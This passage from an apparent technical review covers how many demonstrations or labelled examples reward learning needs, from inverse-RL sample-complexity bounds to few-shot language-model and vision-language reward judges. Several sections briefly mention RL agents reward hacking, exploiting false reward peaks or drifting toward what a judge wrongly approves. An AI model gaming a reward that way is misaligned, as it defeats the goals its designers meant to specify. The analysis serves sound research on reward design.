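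$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For 10 features, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, the formula gives $2{,}000 \times \ln 400$, or about 12,000 expert trajectories.

Syed and Schapire reduced the dependence on the number of features in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). They assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, so that the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Errors in different features then can't accumulate, and the factor $k$ in front of the logarithm disappears:

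$$m \geq \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

In the best case, where the features can express the true reward and planning is exact, $\epsilon'$ is a third of the permitted shortfall. Because the number of trajectories required is proportional to $1/\epsilon'^2$, this multiplies it by nine, and the theorem still requires about 10,800 trajectories for the same 10 features. Syed and Schapire's formula has a large advantage over Abbeel and Ng's only when there are many features. For 1,000 features, it gives about 19,000 trajectories, compared with about 2.1 million from Abbeel and Ng's.

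These numbers are sufficient, but a particular task may need far fewer. They are high because they have to cover experts and environments as random as the feature limits permit. If the starting state is fixed and both the expert and the environment are deterministic, one full trajectory gives every feature total exactly.

### Lower bounds that count something else

A lower bound on the number of demonstrations would show that no method can succeed with fewer. Two well-known lower bounds for IRL don't bound this number, though it is easy to think they do.

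Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities. They construct a family of problems with very similar transitions, where each problem has a reward that suits only that problem. A learner with too little data can't tell which problem it faces, so it often chooses a reward that produces the wrong policy. Their lower bound on the data required grows in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of states. With their constants, a learner facing 1,000 states is wrong at least half the time if it sees fewer than about 800 samples. The theorem bounds the length of one observed trajectory, although Metelli and colleagues describe it as a bound on the number of trajectories.

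Metelli and colleagues ask how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible reward set, so that every reward in the true set has a close match in the estimated one and the reverse. Their learner can query a simulator in any state, with any action and at any time step. Each query returns a next state and the action the expert would take. For moderate confidence, the number of queries must be at least of order

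$$\frac{H^3 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the permitted error in the rewards. Consider 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence. With the constants in the theorem, some problems of that size need about 7 million queries, or about 700,000 if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Sampling every combination equally often achieves the same order, apart from logarithmic factors.

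The main proof assumes the expert's policy is known, so the learner uses the 7 million queries only to learn how the environment works. The expert's policy affects this analysis only through which actions the expert ever takes, not how often.

| Result | What it counts | Example | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Expert trajectories | 12,000 for 10 features | Sufficient |
| Syed and Schapire | Expert trajectories | 10,800 for 10 features | Sufficient |
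| Komanduru and Honorio | Samples in an observed trajectory | 800 for 1,000 states | Necessary in the worst case |
| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator queries | 7 million for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps | Necessary in the worst case |

None of these results establishes a minimum number of demonstrations for IRL. Gumbsch and colleagues say it requires tens to hundreds of episodes, but that is far fewer than the results show to be sufficient, and it doesn't follow from the lower bounds.

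Metelli and colleagues also found that when rewards can depend only on the state, like the reusable part of AIRL's, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can greatly change the feasible set. Without that restriction, a small error has only a small effect. Suppose the expert's action leads to one state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to another, while the alternative action leads to each half the time. The first state must then be at least as good as the second. If the learner estimates that the expert's action leads to the first state slightly less than half the time, it concludes that the second is at least as good as the first.

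### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can remove ambiguity that more demonstrations in the first can't. Suppose builders lengthen route A to six steps, and the walker now takes it on 55% of trips. Under the maximum entropy model, $c - 4d$ must then be about 0.2. Together with $c - 2d = 2.2$, this gives a step cost of 1 and a grass penalty of 4.2. But if both routes become two steps longer, the difference in their returns is still $c - 2d$, so the new trips can't separate the step cost from the grass penalty.

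Rearranging an environment is often easier than getting another demonstration, since a laboratory can move objects or change their weight, while each demonstration requires a skilled person. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, therefore chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

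The paper proves that the worst shortfall across the available environments then falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the total number of expert trajectories. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in Abbeel and Ng's formula. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. This faster rate requires stronger assumptions, namely that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known level of randomness and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a new environment, an agent may also need parts of the reward that none of the available environments revealed, and more demonstrations in the available ones won't reduce the resulting error.

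In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the shortfall that simple cycling reached with 100. However, the guarantee applies only to the version with the warm-up, which took about 60 trajectories to catch up. The method often chose mazes with no solution, where the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. When every environment revealed the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit. All the tests used small simulated problems with at most 49 states.

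### How many demonstrations a prior replaces

The bounds above assume nothing about which rewards are likely. Bayes' rule shows how much such knowledge is worth. Suppose that exactly one reward from a list of candidates is true, and that each demonstration is four times as likely under the true reward as under any rival. If the true reward has a prior probability of $p$, its probability after $n$ independent demonstrations is

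$$\frac{4^n p}{4^n p + (1 - p)}.$$

| Demonstrations | 1,024 equally likely candidates | 8 equally likely candidates | Prior gives the truth 1 chance in 1,000 | Prior excludes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 69.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 97.3% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 99.8% | 80.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 98.5% | over 99.9% | 98.5% | 0% |

With 1,024 equally likely candidates, a learner needs eight demonstrations to reach 95% confidence, since seven give only 94.1%. A learner that has already narrowed the list to eight candidates needs four. The number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list of a million would need 13.

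The saving disappears if the prior is wrong. A learner that strongly favours a few rewards but gives the true one only 1 chance in 1,000 needs eight demonstrations again. If it excludes the true reward, no number of demonstrations is enough, because multiplying zero by four repeatedly still gives zero. In this example, the learner's beliefs wouldn't change, since every demonstration is equally likely under all the rivals. In practice, one rival usually fits better than the rest, and the learner becomes increasingly confident in that wrong reward.

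The assumed factor of four also leaves out the ambiguity described earlier. For the walker on the original routes, a penalty of 4.2 with a step cost of 1 predicts the same trips as a penalty of 2.2 with a step cost of 0, so the factor between them is 1 and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. A prior can choose between them, for example by ruling out free steps, but that choice then rests on the prior alone. If the choice is wrong, the demonstrations will not reveal the mistake.

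### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

Ramachandran and Amir's method allows a designer to write a prior by hand, but this is hardly possible for rewards computed from images. Meta-IRL instead learns the prior from demonstrations of other tasks.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network that computes rewards from images. They look for good starting weights, $\theta$. From these weights, a few gradient steps of maximum-entropy IRL on a few demonstrations should produce a reward that makes other demonstrations of the same task likely. One such step is

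$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ measures how badly the current reward explains the demonstrations and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training repeats this for many tasks and adjusts $\theta$ each time. The starting weights then work much like a prior, because a few steps can reach the rewards near $\theta$ but not those far from it.

In simulated houses, the researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and tested on 236 new ones, with five demonstrations of each. Their method succeeded on 52.3% of tasks that required moving an object, compared with 42.4% for a network trained from scratch. On plain navigation, the rates were 90.7% and 87.9%. The paper reports overall success rates of 77.3% and 65.4%, which overstates the gain. The other methods' totals weight the two kinds of task about equally, and the same weighting would give their method about 72%.

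The five demonstrations were still essential, as the starting weights alone gave an overall success rate of 20.7%. The more obvious approach of training one network on all the earlier tasks together and then fine-tuning it on the new task gave 60.8%, worse than training from scratch. In a separate navigation test on maps built from video-game images, the learned prior helped a great deal with a few demonstrations, but training from scratch did as well with 20 or more.

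The method in Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) needs only one demonstration of a new task. One network converts the demonstration into a short numerical code, which might represent the position of the goal. Another, with the same form as AIRL's, computes a reward from the state, the action and this code. The reward network could ignore the code, so the researchers add a training term that favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the code can be inferred. Unlike Xu and colleagues' method, this one doesn't need the earlier demonstrations sorted by task.

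They trained on 100 tasks in each of three simulated settings. In a fourth, a four-legged robot had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so the learner had to choose between two candidates from a single demonstration. In the harder tests, the researchers changed the environment after the demonstration. In a maze, they showed the learner a route to a new goal and then moved the barrier to the other side. Policies that imitated the demonstration had average returns of about $-29$. An agent trained on the inferred reward reached $-9.0$, close to the expert's $-5.4$. With two of its legs disabled, the four-legged robot had a return of 153 when trained on the inferred reward, compared with 331 for the expert, while every other method had a negative return.

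Although the method used only one demonstration, learning the prior for the maze took about 32 million simulated steps. Training an agent on the inferred reward then took another 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million on the true reward.

Both methods assume that the demonstrators behave roughly optimally. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by training on tasks whose rewards are known. Its network learns to predict a state's reward from the state and some demonstrations. Maximum entropy would treat a consistent mistake as a preference, but this network can correct for it because the training data pair the same mistake with the true reward.

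In one experiment, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator's arm only reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL made no progress. On a simpler reaching task, the method worked well even with a single demonstration of mostly random movements.

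The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards, for a total of 128,000 demonstrations and 12.8 million labels. A simulator with a known reward can produce the labels automatically. The researchers also tried smaller training sets, with demonstrations that circled the wrong position. Cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the distance covered from 93% to 50% on the reaching task, and from 78% to 2% on the pick-and-place task. Where the labelled states left gaps, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that led to reward hacking.

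Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their approach makes the best possible use of the demonstrations as the training data grow without limit. The inferred reward approaches the average of all possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations, and the best policy for this average has the highest expected return possible with the available information. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the new task and its demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't give the number of tasks or demonstrations that is enough in practice.

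### Guarantees for prompted models

Like these systems, a prompted foundation model has learned from a great deal of other material before it receives the user's examples, but none of the guarantees above covers it. The theorems of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire apply only to particular algorithms that calculate feature totals. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee requires training tasks with known rewards, drawn from the same distribution as the user's task, and general pretraining data do not meet that requirement.

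Users also can't look up the probability the model assigns to their aim. A model that has effectively narrowed the possibilities to eight might need only a few examples, but one that assigns the user's aim a very low probability could need many more. The Bayesian calculation doesn't show which case applies, or whether the model combines its prior with the examples even roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

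However, a user can test any judge statistically if its weights and prompt stay fixed. Suppose a person labels 59 randomly chosen episodes that weren't in the prompt, and the judge gives the correct verdict on all of them. If its true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of this would be at most $0.95^{59}$, just under 5%. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. This test needs many more human labels than the handful of examples in the prompt, and its result applies only to episodes like those tested. Once an agent starts training on the verdicts, its behaviour changes and tends to move towards anything the judge wrongly approves.

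## GPT-3 as a reward judge prompted with one or ten labelled examples

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues introduced the idea of using a prompted language model as the reward function in RL. Their judge was a version of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model far weaker than the models of 2026. It needed very few examples, but much of its accuracy depended on short explanations attached to them.

### From an episode to a reward of 0 or 1

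The user writes the examples once, before training. After each episode, a hand-written program turns the agent's states and actions into text, which goes into the prompt with the task description, the examples and the question. A second program looks for "Yes" or "No" in GPT-3's answer and converts it to a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode.

Someone has to write new versions of both programs for each kind of task, and the number of examples doesn't reflect this work. The reward is also coarse, since two negotiations that both count as stubborn get the same reward of 1 even if one is much more stubborn.

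### One explained example in the Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent plays the second player for a user who would rather get nothing than accept an unfair offer.

Kwon and colleagues simulated five such users so they could check every verdict against a known rule. One user rejected offers below 30% of the total, and another rejected those below 60%. Two rejected unfair offers, one if they were below \$10 and the other if they were below \$100. The fifth rejected anything except an equal split. One version of the prompt contained ten random splits, each with the second player's action and a verdict on it, and another contained a single split with a verdict and a short explanation. They also trained a small neural network on the same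 examples in numerical form, then tested both GPT-3 and the network on 50 other proposals, with three random seeds.

GPT-3 and the small network were about equally accurate with ten examples, but only GPT-3 stayed accurate with one. However, removing the explanation from that single example lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by 31.67 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the agents trained on its labels by 28.8 points.

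One label without an explanation isn't enough to identify a user's cut-off. If the user rejects an offer of 20%, the cut-off could be anywhere above 20%. Labels for ten offers drawn uniformly at random would narrow it to a range about 18 points wide on average, which is why even a tiny network can learn adequately from ten labels. When there is only one label, the user's explanation can add information the label leaves out, such as whether the problem was the share or the dollar amount.

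The network accepted only numbers, so it never received the explanation. The one-example result therefore shows the benefit of a judge that can read explanations, and doesn't show that GPT-3 learned more from the same label. The researchers did give the network one advantage by keeping whichever version scored best on the 50 test proposals.

This baseline is supervised reward learning, which fits a classifier to labels. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare GPT-3 with IRL, and their examples include labelled bad behaviour, which expert demonstrations lack. This hardly matters in the Ultimatum Game, because there are only two actions and labelling a rejection as wrong reveals that the user would have accepted. It matters more in a longer task, because knowing that one negotiation wasn't stubborn doesn't show what a stubborn one looks like.

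### Negotiating in a chosen style

The second few-shot test used DealOrNoDeal, a bargaining task that can last 100 steps. An agent called Alice divides books, hats and balls with a fixed partner called Bob, and each privately values the items differently. Kwon and colleagues trained Alice to negotiate in four styles. A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps making the same one, a competitive one gets more points than Bob, and a push-over gets fewer.

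The prompt named the style but didn't define it. It contained three example negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation.

| Source of the reward | Correct verdicts during training | Accuracy of the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with three explained examples | 90% | 80% |
| Small network trained on the same three, without explanations | 50% | 33% |
| The true rule | – | 84% |

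The network needed hundreds more human-labelled examples to match GPT-3's judgements, although GPT-3 had already learned what "stubborn" means.

The researchers then varied the prompt for the stubborn style, one part at a time. With the original prompt, 97% of GPT-3's verdicts were correct. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms such as "obstinate" gave 91% on average, and using other example negotiations gave 93%. Rewording or removing the explanations that came with the examples gave 79%. Accuracy therefore depended most on the explanations and fairly little on which negotiations were used.

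In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style, and some made up their own, such as "polite" and "ambitious". They each picked three negotiations from a list of ten, then labelled and explained them. For each person, the researchers trained one agent from these examples and another from the same examples with the "Yes" and "No" labels flipped. People rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.72 for the first agent and 1.56 for the second. The labels clearly influenced training, but an agent with the opposite style is a weak comparison. The study had no agent trained from the style's name alone, so it doesn't show how much the examples added.

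### Do the examples or the prior do the work?

GPT-3 could also judge some behaviour without any examples. Kwon and colleagues gave it the payoffs of four well-known two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked which outcomes met a criterion such as the greatest total welfare. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt included no criterion. When the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the outcomes, accuracy fell for most criteria. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard versions of these games.

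So GPT-3's prior can account for much of its performance as a judge. Putting wrong labels on the examples is one way to measure what they add. Random labels remove the link between the examples and their verdicts, while flipped labels reverse it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reviews earlier evidence on the effect of labels in prompts. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels barely reduced accuracy. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models of GPT-3's size could eventually adopt flipped labels, while smaller ones could not.

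Krishna Kumar then tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had an average accuracy of 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On short film reviews, flipped labels cut its accuracy from about 90% to 47%. Accuracy would have stayed near 90% if the model had ignored the flipped labels, and fallen to about 10% if it had fully adopted their new meaning. It followed them on roughly half the reviews, so the examples disrupted its prior but did not replace it.

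*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, including models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The outcome seems to depend on the task as well as model size.

A model's training also affects how it uses the examples in its prompt. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes vision-language models that had extra training in using their examples. Shuffling the examples' answers or images lowered these models' scores by 33 to 52 percentage points, but lowered the score of the model without this training much less. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), models that take audio input learned the answer format and the list of possible labels from their examples, but mostly did not learn which sounds went with which labels. A judge can therefore appear to have understood a user's examples when it has learned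 only how to phrase its verdicts.

If every example in a prompt has the same label, a model may fail to give any other label, even when it is correct. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, which have no training in following instructions, on prompts with eight identically labelled examples. When the correct answer was the missing label, the models got at most 12% of the test items right. One of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 42% when seven of the eight labels matched and 0% when all eight did.

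Liu's tasks were simple, such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Even so, a user who puts only successful episodes in a judge's prompt also gives every example the same label, and the judge might then approve everything. GPT-3 was less fragile in the stubbornness test. Its 93% average with other negotiations included example sets with only positive or only negative labels, but each of those examples also had an explanation.

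These experiments mostly involve small open models, so they don't establish how far the strongest models of 2026 would follow a user's labels against their own judgement.

### What an explanation is worth

Newer models also judge better when given reasons. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could predict the preferences of individual people. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses, producing 4,200 judgements. Each prompt included between one and eight of an annotator's earlier judgements, and some also included the annotator's reasons, a log of how they had used the interface, or both.

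Adding the examples improved the judge's accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points. Reasons gave the largest gains, while the logs often reduced accuracy. The reasons also took the most work to collect, since annotators had to watch replays of their own sessions and talk through each decision. Eight examples with reasons therefore took more human time than eight without, though both count as eight labels.

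*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how many examples a verbal description can replace. Each model had to estimate a hidden average from a few noisy numbers. In one condition, the prompt also included a sentence giving the average's approximate value and likely error, which was as informative as 36 more numbers. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B used this sentence about as well as an ideal statistician would, but with reasoning off, no model got even a third of the ideal benefit.

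If the prompt gave a 10% chance that the one-sentence description was wrong, the description's ideal benefit fell from about 35 examples to five. Estimating an average is much simpler than judging behaviour, so these numbers don't transfer to rewards. But they make it plausible that one accurate sentence could replace many labels, as in the Ultimatum Game, and that one that may be wrong is worth far less.

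Examples without reasoning can make a capable model worse. In *MedUPS* (2026), on the diagnosis of uncommon medical cases, five examples that gave only the answer lowered the accuracy of every open model and both frontier variants. The researchers think the bare answers led the models to reason less. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the best number of examples ranged from zero to eight across five models. Two examples raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 but lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27.

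Models may also use explanations differently when there are more of them. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B geometry examples with corrupted working. The corruption barely changed accuracy with 16 examples but clearly reduced it with 128, so the models seem to have gained little from the steps when there were few examples. This differs from the GPT-3 results, perhaps because an explanation of a user's taste tells the model something it can't work out for itself, whereas a model may already know how to solve a geometry problem.

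### Few-shot judges in 2026

For recent judges, the choice of model matters more than the examples in the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very difficult questions. The judges also saw the correct answer to each question. The study used a minimal prompt, a longer one with four examples, and an even longer one with more examples and detailed rules.

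The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and changing the model shifted it by 1.2 points. On 47 ambiguous answers, changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 2.1 points and changing the model shifted it by 12.7. The verdicts counted as correct were based partly on agreement among the judges themselves, which probably inflates their measured accuracy. The examples always came with longer instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions.

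However, the longer prompts changed the type of mistake. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers, compared with 52.4% with the longest prompt. Since total accuracy hardly changed, wrong acceptances fell from roughly three per hundred verdicts to two. This could matter a great deal in RL, where wrong acceptances encourage reward hacking and wrong rejections are more likely to slow learning. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, wrong acceptances made up at least 96.6% of errors with every prompt.

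Examples and detailed instructions seem to help more when the standard is subjective. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models rate sentences for toxicity, agreement with human ratings rose from 0.910 with the minimal prompt to 0.941 with the longest prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement. For sentiment, where people agreed more with each other, the models' agreement with human ratings stayed at about 0.96.

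*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine methods of prompting four open models to act as judges. One method supplied examples of high and low quality. The judge model accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting method for 1.2%. The combination of judge and method accounted for a further 5.6%, because a method that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. A prompt tuned for one judge therefore may not work for another.

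### Putting human preferences in the prompt

A person can compare behaviours as the agent learns instead of labelling examples in advance. In preference-based RL, a network usually learns the reward from these comparisons without any prior knowledge, and may need thousands of them. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the preferences into a language model's prompt.

GPT-4 first reads a task description and the simulated environment's code, then writes six reward functions as programs. The researchers train an agent on each one and show videos of the results to a person, who picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 receives the reward functions behind those two videos, along with records of how training went, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person chooses the best of the five winners.

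Yu and colleagues count each comparison of two videos as one query. In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

The experiments compared ICPL with three preference-based methods on nine simulated tasks, using a known reward in place of a person's preferences. All the methods solved the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, ICPL scored higher with 49 queries than any of the other methods did with 15,000. The table gives the scores for a four-legged robot (Ant), a humanoid and a robot hand (ShadowHand), where higher is better.

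| Method | Queries | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best preference-based baseline | 49 | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.26 |
| Best preference-based baseline | 15,000 | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.32 |
| 30 GPT-4 reward functions without feedback | 0 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 |

In the third row, GPT-4 had no preferences in its prompt and relied on its prior and its access to the code. The reward functions it wrote still beat the 15,000-query baselines on all seven harder tasks. Their lead over the best of those baselines was about 71% of ICPL's lead on ShadowHand, but only about 23% on Ant.

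The zero in that row is an undercount, because the researchers used the true task score to pick the best of the 30 results. A person would need 29 comparisons to do the same. Each method's score is also the best of five complete experiments, while its query count covers only one.

ICPL needs fewer human comparisons but more training. It trains 30 agents in each experiment, which took less than a day on one graphics processor. Training that many on a physical robot would be impractical.

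Real people were less consistent than simulated ones. With preferences from five volunteers, ICPL beat the version without feedback by about 18% on average over five tasks, compared with 27% with simulated preferences. With the volunteers, the gain was 55% on the quadcopter task and averaged about 9% on the other four.

Preferences may be most useful when nobody can write down a score. Yu and colleagues also asked volunteers to help a simulated humanoid jump like a person. Early reward functions led it to lift one leg and push off with the other. After several rounds of feedback, it bent both legs and jumped with them together. Most of the 20 people who evaluated the results preferred this to the jump learned without feedback.

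### Adapting to a new person's choices

ICPL starts from scratch for each user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead trains a network on many people's choices so that it can infer a new person's reward from a few choices in its input. The network's weights stay fixed for the new person, as with a prompted foundation model, but its training on related tasks makes it closer to meta-IRL than to GPT-3.

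They assume that if one option has a reward $\Delta$ higher than another, a person chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A person with $\Delta = 4$ chooses the better option 98.2% of the time, and a person with $\Delta = 8$ chooses it 99.97% of the time. Over a handful of decisions, the two will usually make identical choices, although the second has a much stronger preference.

Response times can reveal the difference, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the person chooses the first option and $-1$ otherwise, and let $t$ be the time taken. In a standard model of decision-making,

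$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

For $\Delta = 4$, the average time is 0.12 in the model's units, and for $\Delta = 8$ it is 0.06. The second person decides about twice as fast.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer network can't always predict a new person's choices correctly from earlier choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The limit comes from the network, which has to convert average choices into rewards with one fixed linear rule. Dividing choices by response times makes the relationship linear, so the rule works. Under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's reward weights from enough varied choices, so Sun and colleagues go too far in presenting their result as a basic limit of binary preferences.

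The researchers also trained a larger network with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters. On simulated people unlike those in its training data, it reached 69.4% accuracy without response times and 87.5% with them. The gain was smaller on real food choices by 42 people. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, they raised it from 58.1% to 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

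## Demonstration videos in the prompt of a vision-language model

A program had to turn an episode into text before GPT-3 could evaluate it. Ma and colleagues' Generative Value Learning (GVL) instead has a vision-language model (VLM) estimate progress directly from video frames. Putting one demonstration in the prompt made the estimates much better on difficult tasks. However, the measure they used would also give a perfect score to estimates that simply rise with elapsed time, and in tests from 2026, VLMs often failed to detect when a robot lost progress.

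### From a video to percentages

GVL counts frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration as $t/T$ complete, so the percentage for a state depends on the expert's pace. If a person takes 20 seconds to put a bowl on a plate and grips the bowl after 10, the task counts as 50% complete at the grip. If a slower person grips the bowl after 20 seconds and finishes after 30, the same state counts as 67%.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without any further training. To score a new video, GVL goes through these steps:

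1. Reduce the video to 30 frames.
2. Show the model the first frame and tell it that this is 0% complete.
3. Shuffle the frames and put them in the prompt with a description of the task.
4. Have the model describe each frame and give it a whole-number percentage, one frame after another.
5. Return the percentages to chronological order.

The frames are shuffled because, when they were in order, the model produced steadily rising percentages for almost every video, whether or not the robot was making progress. The first frame has to stay in place because many videos look equally plausible backwards, and without it the model couldn't distinguish putting the bowl on the plate from taking it off.

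The model also produces all the percentages in one sequence, so each estimate can take the earlier ones into account. If $\sigma(k)$ is the frame in position $k$ after shuffling, the model computes

$$v_{\sigma(k)} = \mathrm{VLM}\left(D,\ g,\ o_1,\ o_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, o_{\sigma(T)},\ v_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, v_{\sigma(k-1)}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the task description, $o_t$ is the image in frame $t$, and $v_t$ is the percentage the model gives that frame. $D$ contains the labelled demonstrations, if there are any. Because the prompt includes frames from the whole video, GVL can score an episode only once it has ended.

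### Value-order correlation

Hardly any robot videos come with human estimates of progress, so Ma and colleagues needed a measure that works without them. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. It runs from $-1$, for exactly reversed, to 1, for exactly right. One standard formula, Spearman's, is

$$\mathrm{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

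where $n$ is the number of frames and $d_t$ is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when sorted by predicted progress.

Suppose a video of the bowl task has five frames and the model gives them 0, 30, 20, 60 and 90%. The second and third frames are each ranked one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the VOC is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The table adds two other cases.

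| Video and source of the score | Percentages for frames 1 to 5 | Position by percentage | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert places the bowl, scored by a VLM | 0, 30, 20, 60, 90 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 0.9 |
| Robot lifts the bowl and drops it, scored by a VLM | 0, 40, 70, 30, 10 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 | 0.1 |
| Either video, scored by a stopwatch | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 |

A high VOC is a good sign only when the video shows an expert. In the second row, the low VOC is correct because the robot lost its progress. The stopwatch gets 1.0 on both videos without using the images. GVL can't do this because shuffling the frames hides the time from the model, so its VOC reflects something in the images. But a method that receives the frames in order can get a high VOC just by counting them.

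VOC also ignores the size of the percentages, so estimates of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4% would get a perfect score on a completed task. Ma and colleagues add that it doesn't suit tasks such as wiping or stirring, whose frames have no single correct order.

### One demonstration on each of 250 tasks

Without any demonstrations, GVL's VOC scores were mostly positive on 1,000 videos from 50 public robot datasets. On one of these datasets, RT-1, the average VOC was 0.74, but it fell to $-0.08$ when the model scored each frame separately, without seeing the rest of the video.

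Ma and colleagues then tested their method on 250 household tasks performed with ALOHA, a two-armed robot. These tasks took longer and needed finer movements, such as folding a dress into eighths or removing three gears from a board. They scored 500 videos, two human-operated demonstrations of each task. With no example in the prompt, the median VOC was 0.12, and just over 60% of the videos had a positive score. Adding one other demonstration of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37 and the share of positive scores to 90%.

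On 13 tasks with plenty of recordings, the average VOC rose steadily as the number of demonstrations in the prompt went from zero to five, or 150 images. A video of a person doing the task by hand also improved the estimates for the robot.

It is less clear what the model learned from the example. A demonstration of a different task also improved the scores, though less than one of the same task did. Ma and colleagues suggest that such an example conveys the answer format and a general notion of progress. They attribute a cluster of scores at exactly $-1$ to refusals and answers that ignored the template, so an example that only taught the model the answer format would also have raised the scores. The extra benefit from a demonstration of the same task is better evidence that the model used the demonstration's content.

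The model used the task description. When the researchers paired the videos for each of the 13 tasks with all 13 descriptions, the matching description gave the highest VOC for nine tasks. For many mismatched pairs, the model declined to answer because the frames were unrelated to the description. Without shuffling, it gave high scores regardless of the description.

The experiment uses only one expert trajectory per task and no human labels. Each new video requires one model call with about 60 images.

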